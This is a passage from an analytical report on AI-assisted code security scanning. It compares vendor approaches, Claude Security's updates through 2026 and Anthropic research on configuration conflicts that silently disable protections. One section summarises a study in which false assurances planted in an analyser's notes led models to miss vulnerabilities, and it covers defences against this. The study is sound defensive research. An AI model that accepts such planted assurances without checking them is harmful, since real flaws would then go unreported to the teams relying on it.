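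OpenAI and Semgrep disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI objected to starting from a scanner's findings, whereas Semgrep's model starts from a list of places in the code, without any judgment on whether the checks there work. OpenAI's worry about looking in too few places still applies to code that static analysis doesn't select. A search for candidate places might easily miss the buffer calculation in CGIF, for example.

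### What models do with an analyser's notes

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, ran an experiment that bears on OpenAI's worry about inherited assumptions. They built an analyser for C and C++ that writes notes about the risky operations in a function, such as reading from an array. Each note lists the conditions that always hold at that point and any protection the function lacks.

Liu and Gao asked models whether each function in 916 pairs was vulnerable. Each pair consisted of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. They changed only the notes, not the code. Some notes were true, some were false assurances that a missing check existed, and some were false alarms that an existing check was missing. One false assurance was that line 12 made sure an index wasn't negative, when line 12 only returned from the function. They ran 16,572 audits across eleven model configurations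 from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could be chance. The effect of false notes varied greatly with their content. The model deepseek-chat identified 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. In the same comparison, four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 points.

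False alarms, by contrast, did not make any configuration significantly less accurate. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the repaired functions when the notes were true and 79% when they contained false alarms. The false alarms led the model to look for the check, which it found.

The models could often detect the false assurances when prompted to check them. In its answers, deepseek-chat openly disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao prompted it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the alarms and 76% of the assurances.

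Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify didn't reliably help. It raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on one set of vulnerable functions with false assurances, but only from 38% to 45% on a fresh set, a gain that could be chance. A separate verification step worked better. The model first checked every note against the code, then audited the function with the refuted notes marked. In a final test on new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% and an Alibaba model's from 78% to 84%, though the second gain could also be chance.

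These results only partly support OpenAI. An ordinary SAST report lists alarms, which models tend to check. A model might take a function's absence from the report as a sign that it is safe, but Liu and Gao didn't test that. It is riskier to give the model the analyser's judgement that a value is already safe. In a hybrid like Semgrep's, it would be safer to give the model a sanitiser's code than a label marking the sanitiser as effective.

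A model that checks alarms can also reject too many of them. When asked to verify the notes, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the true concerns. Some of those concerns may have been harmless in practice, because other parts of the program can provide the missing protection. But a team that uses a model to clear a scanner's backlog could dismiss real vulnerabilities.

The order of the steps may matter too. In an early trial, Liu and Gao had the model reach a verdict, then read the notes and reconsider. True notes then improved accuracy by about five points, although Liu and Gao didn't repeat this in the final test. The result suggests letting the agent finish its own search before showing it the scanner's report, a compromise that OpenAI's post doesn't discuss.

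These results all come from single functions in C and C++, with notes that the researchers wrote or altered. They tested no Claude or OpenAI model, so the size of the effect in Claude Security or Codex Security is unknown.

### GitHub and Snyk add models to their scanners

GitHub combined rules with models by using them for different programming languages. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) announced in October that a model would check changes in languages and frameworks that CodeQL doesn't cover, including PHP, shell scripts and Terraform files, which define cloud settings. GitHub marks these findings as AI-generated and treats them as advice, so they can't block a merge.

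This follows the vendors' February advice to keep models out of release gates. It also means a PHP project has no gate unless the team adds another scanner. The division by language does little to help find access-control flaws, where standard rules are weakest. The invoice page is written in Python, which CodeQL supports, so it would probably still be checked only by CodeQL's rules.

Snyk (2026) announced on 7 May that it had built Claude into its platform to find vulnerabilities, rank them and prepare fixes. The integration covers a company's own code, its dependencies and its containers, which package an application with the software it needs to run. In its press release, Snyk doesn't explain how the platform combines Claude's findings with those from its rules or give any test results.

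The release quotes Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, as saying that "detection was never the bottleneck" in AI security. Snyk had written almost the same thing in February to play down Anthropic's new tool. The remark is odd because Anthropic sells a detection tool, but it suits the partner that issued the release.

### What Anthropic added between April and December

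Many of the gaps that vendors named in February were in how findings are managed, and Anthropic began to close those first. On 30 April, it renamed the product Claude Security and opened it to all Enterprise customers. They could now schedule scans, limit a scan to one directory, and export findings as spreadsheet or text files for audit systems. They could also record a reason when they dismissed a finding, which gives auditors some of the history that Cycode had said was missing.

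Team customers had been able to apply for the preview, but Anthropic told them they would get the beta later. According to Anthropic's current help page, the hosted product is still available only on Enterprise plans.

A confidence rating helps a security team decide which reports to read first, but it can't eliminate false positives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Security to Counter AI-Powered Exploit Surge* suggested that Claude Security's rating did, giving teams the "no more false positives" they wanted. In Semgrep's test six weeks after that article, more than a third of Claude Security's reports were false. The current help page no longer lists a confidence rating in findings. Each finding has a written explanation of why Claude reported it, which is easier to check than a rating but harder to sort by.

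In July Anthropic released a Claude Security plugin for Claude Code. It runs inside the developer's own session and uses the models in their account. *Один агент строит модель возможных атак, другой ищет уязвимости* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the plugin divides the work. One agent studies the project and works out how it might be attacked, others search for flaws, and separate agents then check each finding independently. The scan report records which revision of the code the agents scanned, so a team can later tell what a finding referred to.

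The plugin also checks its patches, which vendors had worried about in February. It writes each patch in a separate copy of the repository. Another agent then tries to run the project's tests and looks for signs that the patch leaves the flaw in place, adds a new risk or changes other behaviour. The plugin saves the patches that pass, and the developer decides whether to apply them. Separate agents are a sensible precaution, given how much a separate verification step helped deepseek-chat, but they may miss the same problems if they run on the same model.

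The largest update came on 21 October. *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Security now performs a deep first scan and then examines changes as developers make them. It adjusts how often and how thoroughly it scans to the risk and complexity of each change. Anthropic had introduced scheduled scans in April, saying that teams wanted ongoing coverage. It said in October that they wanted coverage nobody had to schedule, and new projects have no fixed schedule.

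Since the update, Claude also rechecks open findings when code changes and marks a finding as fixed once a patch lands, whoever wrote the patch. If Claude finds the problem again later, it reopens the finding. This should help with the duplicate tickets that inconsistent scans caused in 2025, because a finding no longer has to reappear in every scan to stay open.

However, if the first scan misses a flaw in a file that nobody edits afterwards, later scans that cover only the changes will probably miss it too. A full scan with a conventional scanner rechecks the whole codebase, so newly added rules can find flaws that earlier scans missed.

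Anthropic also moved the hosted scans to its Mythos models, so customers can use the models for scanning without direct access to them. Nathan Hunstad, director of security at the compliance software company Vanta, said Claude Security had found several logic flaws that none of Vanta's other tools had caught. He added that the findings matched Vanta's priorities once his team had written its risk policy into the threat model. His testimony is useful because logic flaws matter most in this comparison, but he didn't name the other tools or say how many reports were false.

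*Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, reports Anthropic's much larger figure of over a million vulnerabilities, found by thousands of organisations using the product since April. Without a precision figure, the total is better evidence of how widely customers use Claude Security than of how well it works.

Claude Security's latest addition is support for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automatic jobs on a repository. Developers can now see vulnerabilities and suggested fixes in the pull request itself, as Smith (2026) reported on 2 December in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*. GitHub lets a team require such a job to succeed before anybody merges, so a team could in principle use Claude Security as a release gate, though varying results would cause problems there.

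Claude Ship, a separate Anthropic product, entered beta in November. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a set of agents that review code, fix pull requests and approve them under a customer's policies. In Claude Security, a person still has to approve every patch.

### Gaps that remain

Anthropic hasn't made scan results repeatable. Fix tracking makes the list of known findings more stable, but it can't show what the scan missed.

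Checking dependencies also remains outside the product's main purpose. The help page's examples of flaws that Claude Security reports range from SQL injection to memory errors, but they don't include third-party components with known vulnerabilities. They also omit passwords left in the code, which Anthropic said in February that static analysis catches well. These are only examples, so Claude may sometimes report such problems, but a company would be unwise to drop its dependency checks or static analysis based on this list.

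Anthropic also says on its product page that Claude Security focuses on high-severity vulnerabilities. A team that has to enforce many minor coding standards would still need rules for that.

Each project can contain at most eight repositories, so a company with 2,000 repositories would need at least 250 projects. It could create them automatically through the new programming interface, and administrators can now control who sees or manages each project. These features provide some of the controls that vendors said the preview lacked, but someone would still have to keep 250 threat models up to date.

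The hosted product doesn't support zero data retention, an arrangement under which a supplier doesn't keep a customer's data. Anthropic directs companies that require it to the plugin, which doesn't include the Mythos-powered scans.

### Protections that were silently off

Anthropic's October research on 25 open-source projects is better evidence about logic flaws than its February search for memory errors. *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) describes how Claude mapped the code attackers could reach and looked for parts that a given installation didn't need to expose. Closing those off makes any unknown vulnerability in them harder to exploit. This research used Claude models, so it is only indirect evidence about Claude Security.

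Constantin reports that Claude went through more than five million lines of code in five languages and flagged 493 issues. It also listed over 17,000 configuration options, of which 3,842 affected a security control. In 162 cases, the software accepted a risky combination of settings without an error or warning, and in 94 of those the combination switched off a protection.

One such problem turned up independently in four projects. Suppose an administrator sets a server to refuse connections from `bad.example`. A connection arrives with only a numerical address, such as `203.0.113.7`, so the server has to look up the name. If another setting has turned off these lookups, the server compares `bad.example` with `203.0.113.7`, finds no match and lets the connection in. The same mismatch would be fairly harmless in a rule that admits only named hosts, because the server would refuse everybody.

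In another case, one setting required every client to prove its identity with a certificate. A second setting should only have delayed that check but instead cancelled it, so the server accepted anyone. The conflict had been in the software for 21 years.

The number of possible option pairs helps explain why people missed these conflicts. If the 3,842 security options were spread evenly over the 25 projects, there would be about 290,000 pairs to check, and an uneven spread would produce more. A taint rule wouldn't help much, since the conflicts don't require untrusted data to reach a dangerous function. The comparison of the two names works as the programmer wrote it, but it permits something the administrator has forbidden. These issues are therefore much more like business logic flaws than like the memory errors from February.

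In the October results, Claude could compare the code with a written policy, because a setting that requires certificates records what the administrator wants. On the invoice page, Claude has to guess the policy. The October results are therefore good evidence that Claude can notice when software breaks its own stated rules, but weaker evidence that it can infer unwritten rules.

The total of 493 also shouldn't be read as 493 vulnerabilities. Eleven of the projects were meant to require a login, but Claude found code in all of them that outsiders could reach without one. Anthropic said the findings in this group weren't immediately exploitable on their own (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning*).

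One such finding was in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Claude identified about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code that anybody could reach without logging in, even if the administrator had disabled the algorithm. OpenSSH processed the key a visitor sent before checking whether it allowed that type of key, the same ordering mistake as in OpenAI's redirect example. Anthropic reported the problem and supplied patches, and OpenSSH 10.5 moved the check before the processing. Claude then found two remaining gaps, one of which was that a visitor could misstate the type of key.
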